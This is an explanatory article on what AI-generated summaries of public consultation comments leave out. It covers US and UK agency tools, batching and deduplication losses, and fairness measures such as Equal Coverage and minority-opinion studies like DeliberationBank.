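# What AI summaries leave out, and how that affects political attention

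## Where AI summaries stand between the public and officials

Governments regularly ask the public for written views on proposed rules, plans and laws, and can receive far more text than officials have time to read. Staff and consultants have traditionally summarized the replies. In the last few years, agencies in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have started giving part of that work to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. An official may now see a page of themes or a chart before seeing any of the replies, and may never read the replies themselves.

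Summaries are meant to leave things out. An omission here is anything in the source that a reader cannot learn from the summary. Omissions matter politically if they fall more often on some views or speakers than on others. Officials have limited time and agenda space, and an issue left out of the summary has to reach them some other way.

### Why agencies want help with the reading

In the United States the reasons are partly legal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency making a rule usually has to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and consider them before finalizing the rule. This process is called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency must also respond to significant comments, which are roughly those that would call for a change in the rule if they were right. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But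 Are Some More Equal Than Others*, report that more than 4,000 new federal rules are issued each year, many through this process, and that courts can throw out a rule if the agency failed to answer significant comments.

An agency's duty to respond depends on the arguments raised, not on how many people raise them. If ten thousand people send copies of one letter and a hydrologist raises an issue nobody else thought of, the agency may have to answer both. Overlooking a single comment can therefore be a serious mistake, but such a comment is hard to find. Over 40 agencies take submissions through the website Regulations.gov, and organized campaigns can send tens or hundreds of thousands of similar messages. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 20 million comments on its net neutrality rules, most of them duplicates or fakes.

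ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, a recommendation from the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, treats the three kinds of comment in its title as separate problems. A mass campaign may consist entirely of real people who agree with each other. A computer-generated comment is written by software, and a falsely attributed one carries the name of someone who never sent it. Older software that groups comments by similar wording handles plain copies reasonably well. It will do worse once campaigners ask a chatbot to phrase one idea many different ways, and Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* argues that this variety will strain agencies' current tools and slow rulemaking further.

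British officials argue more from money and time. In *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counts around 500 public consultations a year and estimates that analysing them costs £20 million, with outside consultants charging up to £100,000 for a single one. A UK government press release from May 2025, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, puts the manual work at 75,000 days a year, which is consistent with DSIT's estimate if a day's work costs about £270. The old method also had flaws. According to DSIT, departments had no standard process, and teams either read, sorted and counted replies by hand, often over many months, or paid a supplier to do it.

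### How a model condenses thousands of texts

A language model writes a summary one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the instruction, the source text and what it has written so far, and picks one of the likely ones. This procedure doesn't require the model to list the points in the source or check that the summary includes each one, unless someone asks for that or builds it around the model. Which points the summary includes depends on patterns from the model's training, the wording of the prompt and the length the user allows.

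The simplest approach is to paste every comment into one prompt and ask for the main points. A big consultation may not fit, because a model can only take in so much text at once and a hundred thousand answers of a hundred words each come to ten million words. If the software cuts off the excess, those comments are lost before summarizing starts. Even when everything fits, a one-page summary has room for perhaps ten points, and the official doesn't see the points that were left out.

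Asking a model to do too much at once also causes trouble on a smaller scale. Raab, who works on a US government comment tool, described tests from April 2024 in which a model had to identify the passages of a letter that counted as comments and sort them into categories, all in response to a single prompt. The model marked passages inconsistently, and some of its categories were more useful than others.

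Software can get around the size limit by splitting the comments into batches, having the model summarize each batch, and then having it summarize the summaries. This process can lose a point that many people make. Suppose 10,000 comments are split into 50 batches of 200, and 100 people report the same problem. If their comments are spread evenly, each batch contains two of them. Two comments out of 200 are easy to leave out, and the model may do so in all 50 summaries. The merging step then has no way to recover the problem. If all 100 comments had been in one batch, they would have made up half of it and been harder to leave out.

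Summaries also lose information when they merge different comments. "The bus stop is too far away" and "a wheelchair cannot get onto the bus" can both become "concerns about access to transport", and an official could act on that phrase without helping the person who wrote the second comment.

Theme extraction produces a count of replies per theme more than a written summary. The software has the model list themes, then assigns each reply to any that fit. Consult, the UK government's tool, works this way, and DSIT has published all the steps. The model first adds background to the consultation question, then labels each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The software sorts the replies into batches by those labels, and the model draws topics from the batches. The model then merges the topics into a much shorter list, rewords them, and matches each reply with topics, giving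 a reason for each match. DSIT's example topics, from an imagined consultation on advertising unhealthy food, include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

This has an advantage over a prose summary, because a reply stays linked to any theme it matched and an analyst can go from the chart back to the letters. But a point that never became a topic can't be matched to one. The published design allows a reply to match no topic, and someone reading only the theme counts would not know what that reply contained. The rewording step also deliberately removes agreement and disagreement from the topic names. Consult records that stance separately, so someone looking at the chart needs to see both. Labels are also very short, so a parent who describes what a week of school lunches costs, and what the family goes without to pay for them, is counted only as one more reply under "making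 healthy food cheaper".

Real systems mix these methods. Raab's tool, CommentNEPA, summarizes each letter, extracts concerns along with quotations, and then sorts them into categories. Keeping the quotations matters because some of the writer's own words stay attached to the category. The tool also stores the model's inputs and outputs at every step so that staff can trace an odd result to the step that produced it.

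### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Software that finds duplicates, and much of the research on what summaries lose, needs a way to calculate whether two texts mean roughly the same thing. The usual method is to compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, produced by a model trained to give similar texts similar lists. The list normally has hundreds of numbers or more, and few of them have a meaning a person could name.

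Suppose two people write about a proposed health rule:

- A: "The rule will close our clinic."
- B: "The rule will close our clinic, and the next one is ninety miles away."

Suppose also that embeddings had only three numbers, and that the model gave A the list (2, 1, 2) and B the list (2, 2, 2). These values are invented for the example. Each list works like an arrow pointing somewhere in space, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

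cosine similarity = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results to get 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 10. The length of an arrow is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 3 for A and about 3.46 for B. So the similarity is 10 / (3 × 3.46), or about 0.96. Arrows in the same direction score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

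Suppose the software treats any two comments with a similarity above 0.95 as near-duplicates and keeps one. Kim and colleagues used this threshold when they prepared comments for their experiment, and it is a sensible way to collapse a letter-writing campaign. With the toy numbers, though, A and B count as the same comment. If the software keeps A, the ninety miles mentioned in B never reach the language model.

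Two sentences can get a high similarity score even if they contradict each other. Many embedding models place "The rule will close our clinic" close to "The rule will not close our clinic," which shares its subject and nearly all its words.

### What US agencies use now

It is hard to tell which rules agencies have used AI on. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, writes in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that agencies do not acknowledge their use of AI in specific rulemakings. Someone who wanted to challenge a rule because AI was used would not know which rule to challenge. The public can see inventories, purchase notices and developers' presentations, which show that a tool exists or that an agency wants it, but seldom what the tool did with a particular set of comments.

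The inventories list 3,611 uses of all kinds of AI across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). In *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, Lee (2026) reported in August that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. Both agencies are using these tools to sort comments, which is a narrower task than summarizing them.

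Official documents also describe DocketScope as a sorting tool. The Drug Enforcement Administration's description covers finding patterns, trends and duplicates, and does not mention summaries by a language model. Kim and colleagues attribute DocketScope to the Department of Justice, but it is a commercial product that parts of the department have planned to buy. The DEA announced plans for 37 subscriptions (DEA, 2025) and then for 35 (DEA, 2026). Between those notices, the Office of the Pardon Attorney published its own, *DocketScope Software INTENT TO AWARD SOLE SOURCE*. The notices do not prove a purchase, though the DEA's second one, a year after its first, suggests that its staff kept using the product.

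The Interior Department's Public Comment Analysis Tool appeared in the federal inventory for 2024, and Kim and colleagues group it with earlier software for classifying and organizing comments. Its status in late 2026 is unconfirmed. The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* reports no "high-impact" AI uses in the department, but that could be true whether the tool is in daily use or retired.

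PermitAI does summarize public comments, through a component called CommentNEPA. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) builds PermitAI for the Department of Energy to speed up reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act. In PNNL's *PermitAI*, a 2026 presentation, the developers reported tests on more than ten real cases from four agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Bureau of Land Management. They reported an average time saving of 94% and judged that the tool extracted and classified comments "generally similarly" to experts. They gave no figure for the concerns it missed, which would be the most useful one. The tool is still a pilot. PNNL (2025) listed CommentNEPA as under development, and PNNL (2026) still called PermitAI a testbed in June. Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal permitting. Public oversight must keep up* asks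 agencies to disclose when they use such tools, on the ground that comments are one of the few ways local residents and Tribes can speak directly into these decisions.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has told the public that it may use AI to help read and respond to comments on certain rules (Chemnick, 2025, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*). According to the National Law Review, the agency's inventory includes a pilot in one regional office that summarizes comments and drafts responses. If the drafts are based on the summaries, anything a summary omits will probably go unanswered, unless a person goes back to the original comments.

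In slides for a Chesapeake Bay advisory committee meeting, Erickson (2026) described staff who paste comments into a chatbot and ask what environmental groups said, what anyone said about erosion, or which letters to reread before a meeting. One interviewee refused to let AI read the letters and used it only as "kind of like an indexing tool". An omission does less damage when the summary sends the reader to the source instead of replacing it.

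DocketScope and the Interior tool are closed to external researchers, so Kim and colleagues tested general-purpose models instead. Agencies usually access such models through cloud services that hold FedRAMP, a federal security certification that covers data security and reliability but not accuracy or fairness.

### Britain, and the US Congress

Consult is officially still in trial, but it has already contributed to a major government decision. In May 2025 DSIT listed it as "pre-deployment", running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model now several generations old. That same month the government announced its first live use, on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, where experts reviewed its themes. By October it had processed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff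 Days*, reported that the review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Yet the UK government's *Consult* (2026), a notice from July, offers departments a waitlist ahead of a full rollout planned for 2027, and in September DSIT was still describing tests on a small number of live consultations.

Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reported in April that the Department for Transport had rolled out its own Consultation Analysis Tool, which runs on Google's Gemini models. The department holds around 55 consultations a year, and a single one can bring in more than 100,000 free-text answers. Councils have piloted a tool called PlanAI for local planning. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG Digital, 2026), from the ministry responsible for local government, includes the assessment that PlanAI helps with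 large volumes but does not replace officers' expertise. Canada's government used language models to process replies to its 2025 consultation on AI, and the UK Home Office has tried out AI summaries of asylum interviews.

Much less is public about the use of AI to summarize constituents' letters to members of Congress. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices have access to chatbots like ChatGPT but are not authorized to use more advanced AI tools. In *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Bobic and Larreal, 2026), Senator Angus King says he uses Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to find data and prepare for hearings, and is more careful with it on analysis. His examples do not involve summarizing mail. An office with a chatbot could easily do that, but access alone is not evidence that any office does, or that Senate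 rules would allow it.

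## What counts as an omission, and what a fair summary would contain

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is a fault only when the reader needed the missing information for their task. An official drafting exemptions to a rule needs to know who asked for one and why. A minister who wants to know how much opposition to expect can skip the drafting points, but needs to know roughly how many people object and what their strongest objections are.

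In *Dont ignore omissions!*, a blog post on computer-generated text, Reiter defines an omission as a text's lack of important information. The wider definition, which counts anything missing, has the practical advantage that two people can agree a point is missing before they argue about whether it mattered.

### One comment, four summaries

Suppose a pharmacist sends this invented reply to a consultation on a licence fee: "I run the only pharmacy in our village. The fee would probably force us to close at weekends, and I strongly oppose it unless small shops are exempt." Here are four ways to summarize it:

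- **Shortening:** "The only pharmacist in a village strongly opposes the fee unless small shops are exempt, as it would probably mean closing at weekends."
- **Omission:** "A pharmacist strongly opposes the fee, as it would probably mean closing at weekends."
- **Softening:** "The only pharmacist in a village has some concerns about the fee, which would probably affect weekend opening, and would welcome an exemption for small shops."
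- **Invention:** "The only pharmacist in a village strongly opposes the fee unless small shops are exempt, as it would probably mean closing for good."

The shortened version uses fewer words but keeps almost all the content. The version with omissions leaves out that the villagers have no other pharmacy and that the pharmacist would accept the fee with an exemption, so an official would file it as plain opposition.

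Softening keeps a point but weakens its force, urgency or opposition. Strictly speaking, it is a kind of omission, since the reader can't learn how strongly the pharmacist objects. It needs its own name because someone checking only for topics would find the fee, the weekends and the exemption in the softened version and approve it.

Invention, which researchers usually call hallucination, adds something that the source doesn't support. The pharmacist never mentioned closing for good. A single deletion can be both an omission and an invention. Deleting "probably" turns the pharmacist's guess into a firm prediction that the pharmacist never made. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, gives a model judge a list of ten hallucination types, one of which is dropping a hedge. Published counts of omissions and hallucinations therefore depend partly on how researchers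 classify such deletions.

One lost exemption request, or even one whole summary, can't show that a summarizer is biased. If a summarizer loses 30% of the points that supporters make and 30% of those that opponents make, the loss is random with respect to the two sides. If it loses 20% from supporters and 50% from opponents, and neither chance nor the length of their letters explains the gap, the loss is systematic. Random loss can still do serious harm, such as when an agency misses a warning about a dangerous bridge, but systematic loss repeatedly falls on the same people.

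### Why researchers study inventions more

In February 2026 Reiter searched the papers of two large conferences on language technology. At ACL 2025, "hallucination" returned 96 papers and "omission" returned none. At EMNLP 2025, the counts were 64 and 1. In an archive of papers from early 2024, the ratio had been only about five to one.

Reiter calls it a quick search, and it probably exaggerates the gap, because a search for "omission" could miss research on the same problem under names like "coverage" or "completeness". Still, the imbalance is hard to explain by vocabulary alone, and it doesn't match the harm in at least one field, medicine. Reiter cites a study of 100 real medical cases in which language models gave potentially seriously harmful responses in 23% of cases, and 76% of those were omissions.

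Omissions are harder to find than unsupported claims. A checker can look for each of a summary's claims in the source, but a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Their method requires someone to choose a fact from the source. They change that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how much less probable the unchanged summary becomes under a language model. The drop should be noticeable if the summary contains the fact. In 80 matched pairs, their best version ranked the summary with the omission as more suspect 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. A simpler version fell to about 60% once they corrected for changes in wording that didn't affect the meaning.

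Choosing which facts a summary should include is the political part of the problem. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) trained software to make this choice using summaries that clinicians wrote before language models became common. The software predicts which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would have included, and flags those missing from an AI summary. A government could train similar software on its old consultation reports, but that software would also miss whatever officials used to overlook.

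General-purpose scores for summaries are a poor test of whether a summary leaves someone out. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tried two of them on a toy debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo wants pastries. On BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, a faithful summary scored 0.79, a summary without Ringo 0.71, and an accurate paraphrase 0.62. On ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, the same three summaries scored 0.86, 0.69 and 0.07. Tuning a system to raise either score would therefore reward copying wording more than including every speaker.

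### Inclusion bias and hallucination bias

In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) separated two ways in which a summary can treat groups differently. Inclusion bias means that people from one group are less likely to appear in the summary than similarly prominent people from another, so an official who reads it hears too little from them. With hallucination bias, the official hears about people who were never in the source, and these invented people come disproportionately from one group.

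They measure inclusion bias with odds, which are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening:

inclusion bias = (odds that the summary mentions a person from group A) / (odds for group B) − 1

Group A is the group with the higher odds of being mentioned. If a summary mentions half of the men in the source and 40% of the women, the odds are 1 for men and 0.67 for women. The men's odds are 50% higher, so the score is 0.5. Equal treatment scores 0. The measure of hallucination bias compares the mix of invented people with an even split.

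A model can show bias in the people it invents without showing it in the people it leaves out. Steen and Markert tested older models, including BART, Pegasus and Llama 2, on news stories in which they had swapped names and pronouns. Gender made little difference to who appeared in the summaries, with inclusion scores between 0 and 0.04, but the people the models invented did show a gender bias. Cunningham and colleagues later applied the distinction to speakers in parliament, separating summaries that leave out what a speaker said from summaries that attribute to the speaker something they didn't say.

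Steen and Markert's definition assumes that a summary should reflect its source, including any imbalance in it, which they call equality of opportunity. The alternative, equality of outcome, would give each group the same presence in the summary regardless of the source. They showed that this choice affects which programs appear biased by testing some deliberately simple ones on CNN and Daily Mail stories in which 62% of the gendered words were male. A program that picked sentences at random had a bias score of 0.15 when measured against an even split, while one built to favor men in sports stories and women in family stories scored only 0.02. When the standard was the mix in the source, the random program scored 0.02 and the stereotyping program 0.10.

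### Dividing ten sentences among a hundred people

Fairness to the people who write comments is just as sensitive to the choice of standard. Take an invented rule that attracts 100 comments:

- 70 people support it and make 2 distinct arguments between them.
- 20 people oppose it and make 5.
- 10 people report legal defects and name 3.

Each person makes one argument, and within a group the arguments are about equally common. So about 35 people make each supporting argument, 4 make each opposing one, and 3 or 4 name each defect. The summary has ten sentences, each with room for one argument.

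Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, set out two of the standards that later researchers kept using. Under proportional representation, groups get space according to their size, so groups with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% would get seven, two and one of ten places. Under equal representation, each group gets the same space, or as close to it as possible, such as 3/4/3. They also borrowed a looser rule from US employment law, under which no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. They didn't recommend one standard over the others, because different uses may call for different kinds of fairness. Researchers still haven't settled on one. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, scored news summaries by both equal and proportional standards.

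A proportional summary lets the reader see at a glance where most people stand, but it is repetitive. Seven sentences on two arguments must include at least five repeats, which leaves no room for three of the five opposing arguments and two of the three legal defects. Summaries also aren't automatically proportional. In one test from *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026), an older extraction method chose ten statements from a larger set. It chose none about infrastructure and transit, which made up 21% of the set, and five about urban planning and environment, which made up 16%. The 18 language models in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) systematically underrepresented minority viewpoints, so small groups may get less than their proportional share.

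Choosing comments by lottery is fair to people but not to arguments, because it usually leaves out the rare ones. If ten of the 100 comments are drawn at random, each person has the same one-in-ten chance of being included. But an argument that 35 people made has a 99% chance of appearing at least once, one that four people made has a 35% chance, and one that a single person made has a 10% chance.

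Naming every distinct argument once solves this and gives a split of 2/5/3, but a reader who judges opinion by space would think that most people opposed the rule. Under the 80% rule, this summary would also count as unfair to the majority, because supporters get 2 sentences for 70 people, a rate of about 3%, against 30% for the people reporting legal defects. To prevent the misreading, a summary can open with "70 of 100 comments supported the rule" and use the rest of its space for the arguments. That works well for supporters and opponents, though the headcount covers only people who chose to write in.

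Finally, a summary can give space according to relevance to the decision. An agency lawyer might want the three legal defects first, in detail, and the supporting arguments in a single clause. The split depends on who is deciding what. The objection is that whoever judges relevance, whether an official or a model, decides which comments matter before the reader has seen any of them.

### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

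Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, turned the complaint about repetition into a measure. One summary sentence can stand for many comments, so they count the comments that a sentence covers instead of tracing each sentence to a single author. (Other researchers calculate coverage from embeddings, as in the audit of Canada's 2025 consultation on AI.)

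They first have a language model split the summary into simple sentences with one fact each, and remove sentences that repeat each other. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, then estimates the probability that each comment implies each sentence. A group's coverage is the average of those probabilities over all its comments and all the summary sentences. With K groups, coverage c₁ to c_K for each, and c for all comments together:

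Equal Coverage = (|c − c₁| + |c − c₂| + … + |c − c_K|) / K

Zero means equal coverage, and a higher score means a less fair summary.

In the 2/5/3 summary, every comment implies exactly one of the ten sentences, so coverage is 0.10 for each group and the score is 0. In the 7/2/1 summary, removing repeats leaves five sentences, of which two are supporting, two opposing and one legal. Every supporter's comment implies one of the five, so the supporters' coverage is 0.20. Two-fifths of the opponents' comments do, which gives 0.08, and so do a third of the legal comments, which gives about 0.07. The average for all 100 comments is 0.16. The three groups differ from that average by about 0.04, 0.08 and 0.10, and the average difference is 0.07.

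| Standard | Support / oppose / legal | Distinct arguments included | Equal Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion to people | 7 / 2 / 1 | 5 of 10 | about 0.07 |
| Equal space per group | 3 / 4 / 3 | 9 of 10 | about 0.01 |
| Every argument once | 2 / 5 / 3 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

The Equal Coverage score doesn't show which side got more coverage, and this matters over many summaries. Suppose two equally large sides each write to two consultations. In the first summary, supporters' coverage is 0.05 above average and opponents' is 0.05 below. The score is 0.05 whether the second summary reverses this difference, so that the errors cancel out, or repeats it, which gives opponents a grievance.

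Coverage Parity is meant to catch the repeated error. For every comment, Li and colleagues subtract the average coverage in its set from the comment's own coverage, keeping the plus or minus sign. They then average these differences over all of a group's comments in all the sets. Calling that average d₁ for the first group, d₂ for the second and so on:

Coverage Parity = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d_K|) / K

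The two consultations that cancel out score 0, and the two that lean the same way score 0.05.

In a small study, Li and colleagues checked Equal Coverage against human judgment. They took 25 sets of Amazon reviews where Equal Coverage and proportional representation disagreed about a GPT-3.5 summary, and asked three people to rate each summary's fairness. The ratings agreed with Equal Coverage in 17 cases and with proportional representation in 8. The raters had first listed every unique opinion in the reviews, which may have led them to judge fairness by opinions. Sets of eight short product reviews are also very different from the comments on a contested rule.

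A bad summary can also get a good Equal Coverage score. Text that matches nobody's comment covers every group equally, at zero, and gets a perfect score. A similar effect may explain why, on all five datasets in the same paper, sentences picked at random scored as well as or better than the summaries of all 13 models tested. Random sentences often match few comments other than the one they came from, so the gaps between groups stay small. Anyone using the measure should also report the overall level of coverage.

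### Letter campaigns, lone experts and false names

If a campaign then sends 1,000 copies of one letter supporting the invented rule, supporters become 1,070 of 1,100 commenters, or 97%. A strictly proportional summary then leaves less than a full sentence for everyone else. The splits by group and by argument don't change.

US agencies tend to give weight to arguments rather than the number of comments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells the public in *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* that "the comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters. This seems to hold in practice. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), a working paper on more than 1,000 comment campaigns aimed at the EPA, found that the campaigns drew a limited procedural response and no substantive one.

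An author writing for the Center for Progressive Reform disagrees, arguing that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of public views and preferences. The law doesn't settle the question. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), the notice that contains the Administrative Conference of the United States' recommendation on mass comments, leaves open in a footnote what weight, if any, agencies should give to the number of people on one side. The notice does recommend that agencies include identical comments in the totals they report, even if they don't post every copy online. A summary can do the same by giving the campaign's argument one sentence with "1,000 identical letters" beside it, so that readers can decide how much weight to give the number.

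A point made by a lone expert needs a different kind of protection. Suppose only one of the ten people reporting legal defects notices that the rule contradicts the statute it is based on. If space were allotted by headcount, that person would get a tenth of a sentence. A summary that included the nine other arguments but left this one out would still score about 0.004 on Equal Coverage, which is close to perfect, because the measure averages over groups and the expert's group is otherwise well covered.

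Voting theory offers a minimum guarantee, but it doesn't cover an argument made by only one person. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) tested selection methods built on justified representation. With n people and k places, any group of at least n/k people who share an opinion must include someone who approves of at least one chosen statement. For 100 people and ten sentences, the threshold is ten people. If the commenters in the example each approve only of their own argument, just the two supporting arguments reach it. A summary could include those two, fill the other eight sentences with anything, and still meet the condition. Hafid and colleagues discuss this weakness and use a stricter version in which each chosen statement stands for roughly the same number of people. This version is fairer to large groups, but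 it still doesn't ensure that one person's argument is included.

Naming every argument once protects the expert if all the arguments fit. A ten-sentence summary can't hold 60 arguments, so someone has to judge which ones matter. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the Supreme Court of the United States (2024) paused an EPA air-pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to a concern from the comment period. FDLI, a food and drug law institute, traces the problem to "a single oblique reference within a comment" in its review of the case. Four justices dissented, and according to Harvard EELP, an environmental law program, Justice Barrett's dissent accused the majority of embellishing the commenters' arguments to find the concern in them. A summarizer can easily miss a point if justices with the full record disagree about whether a comment raised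 it. When an agency must answer significant comments, the standard for a fair summary has to include relevance to the decision, with a low bar for inclusion and a link to the original comment.

Abusive and falsely attributed submissions are easier to summarize fairly when the summarizer separates the argument from its author. If a letter insults the staff but also points out a wrong date in the rule, the summary should include the error. A false name matters more when the argument depends on who is speaking. If "a nurse on a night ward" turns out not to exist, the account of the ward is worthless, but anyone can still check the same letter's claim that two sections of the rule contradict each other. Under the ACUS notice, an agency can rely on a comment it knows to be falsely attributed, but should put an anonymized version in the public record.

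Fake commenters distort a headcount more easily than a list of arguments, since each one changes the total. Free Press' *Pro Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* warns against the opposite error of treating real mass comments like the millions that the broadband industry paid for in the net neutrality case. A summary that names each argument once keeps copied comments from dominating, but a chatbot can write 500 different arguments, and each would qualify for a sentence.

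### What readers judged fair

All of these standards come from researchers, lawyers and officials. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) asked readers what they considered fair. They took 50 tweets about the 2016 US election and 50 about the MeToo movement, and used an algorithm to pick 15-tweet summaries ranging from entirely one-sided to evenly balanced. Six people aged 18 to 30 rated 21 of these summaries from "very fair" to "very unfair" and gave their reasons. The raters saw the tweets but not who had written them.

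The raters mostly called balanced summaries of the election tweets very fair and lopsided ones very unfair, citing both the political groups and the opinions. For MeToo, where the groups were men and women, the balance between them didn't affect the ratings. The raters instead judged each summary by whether it represented the range of opinions, probably because they couldn't tell whether a man or a woman had written a tweet.

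The study also tested a score based on opinions. The raters listed the distinct opinions in the tweets and marked how well each summary represented each one, and the researchers calculated how unequal the marks were. When the marks were more unequal, a larger share of raters tended to call the summary very unfair, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. ROUGE scores had weaker correlations, 0.51 to 0.64, with the share who called a summary very fair. ROUGE scored an election summary with twelve Republican tweets and no Democratic ones about the same as one with six of each.

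Six raters are too few to settle what the public thinks, and the same people listed the opinions and judged the summaries. The study also doesn't test the hardest choice, which is whether readers would prefer proportional or equal representation when 70 people repeat two arguments and ten people have found three legal defects. The researchers removed near-duplicates and balanced the groups in advance, with 17, 17 and 16 election tweets and 25 MeToo tweets from each gender, so the two approaches give almost the same summary.

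## Minority opinions, party, language and order of appearance

Real consultations and debates are seldom as evenly balanced as the tweets in that experiment, so some participants are usually in a minority. Researchers use "minority" to mean several things. Suppose a city asks 1,000 residents about charging cars to enter the centre, and 550 support the charge while 450 oppose it. The opponents are on the losing side, but a view that 450 people share isn't rare. One supporter backs the charge because exhaust fumes are ruining the frescoes in a church, which is a rare opinion on the winning side. Thirty residents reply in Somali. They are a small group, but most of them may give the same answers as other residents.

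A summary could treat the opponents fairly but omit the frescoes, or include the frescoes but garble the Somali replies. So a finding about rare opinions gives an official little evidence of how summaries treat losing sides or small groups, and readers need to keep each study's definition of a minority opinion in mind.

### DeliberationBank

The most detailed evidence on rare opinions comes from DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* For each of ten questions, 300 people recruited in the United States answered in their own words, which gave 3,000 opinions. Five of the questions had two sides and five were open-ended, and their subjects ranged from tariffs, refugees and vaccination to tipping and internet influencers.

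Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Six new people evaluated each summary, making 4,500 evaluations. Each evaluator first wrote down their own opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary represented it, how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using the summary. The summaries weren't based on the evaluators' opinions, so a high rating for representativeness meant that someone outside the consultation could find their view in the summary.

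The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to score summaries from 0 to 1 in place of people. They then used it to compare 18 models' summaries of sets of 10 to 300 opinions, checking each summary against every opinion in its set. GPT-5-Mini had the best overall score, 0.622, and a very small version of Qwen3 had the worst, 0.550. Scores rose until the sets reached about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

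To study minority opinions, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would do good or harm, and how AI had changed the respondent's life. They counted respondents as a minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Minority opinions scored lower for representativeness than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

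People can be wrong about how unusual they are, so the researchers also looked for unusual opinions with software. They turned each answer into an embedding and sorted the answers into groups, by stance for tariffs and by topic for AI. Within each group they calculated a local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space around an answer is with how crowded it is around the answer's 20 nearest neighbours:

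local outlier factor = (average density around its neighbours) / (density around the answer itself)

Density here is roughly 1 divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours. If an answer lies 0.4 from its neighbours on average, and those neighbours lie 0.2 from theirs, its factor is about 2. Ordinary answers have a factor of about 1. On tariffs, the researchers defined the minority as the tenth of each stance group with the highest factors, 108 answers in all.

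The software worked within groups, so it could pick out someone on the winning side who had an unusual reason, like the resident worried about frescoes. One respondent thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Another used AI to help ferment kombucha. These outliers scored lower than other opinions, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

The two methods identified almost entirely different people. On tariffs, about 18 people in 1,000 were in both minorities. The published overlap figures imply that about 110 in 1,000 called themselves a minority, so chance would have put about 12 in both. Feeling out of step with the country therefore barely predicts whether a person's answer is unusual. Some of the self-described minority wrote that they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data, as did many others.

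### What "34.4 times" means

The researchers then ran the outlier method on all ten questions, with 300 opinions each. The average gap was 0.0364. As a control, they picked groups of the same size at random and found a gap of 0.0011. They describe the minority gap as 34.4 times larger than the random one.

The large ratio is a poor measure of how much minorities lose. A group picked at random should score the same as everyone else on average, so the true random gap is zero and the measured 0.0011 is noise. If a larger sample had cut that noise to 0.0001, the ratio would have been 364, even with no change to the summaries. The control does show that chance and group size don't explain the gap for minorities.

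The gap is 0.0364 on a scale from 0 to 1. To combine two kinds of rating, the researchers extended the evaluators' five-point scale to run from −1 to 7 and then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.125. The gap is therefore about three-tenths of the step between "slightly represented" and "partially represented". It is also about half the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. The gap is small but not trivial, and it was consistent across models, ranging from 0.0310 to 0.0404.

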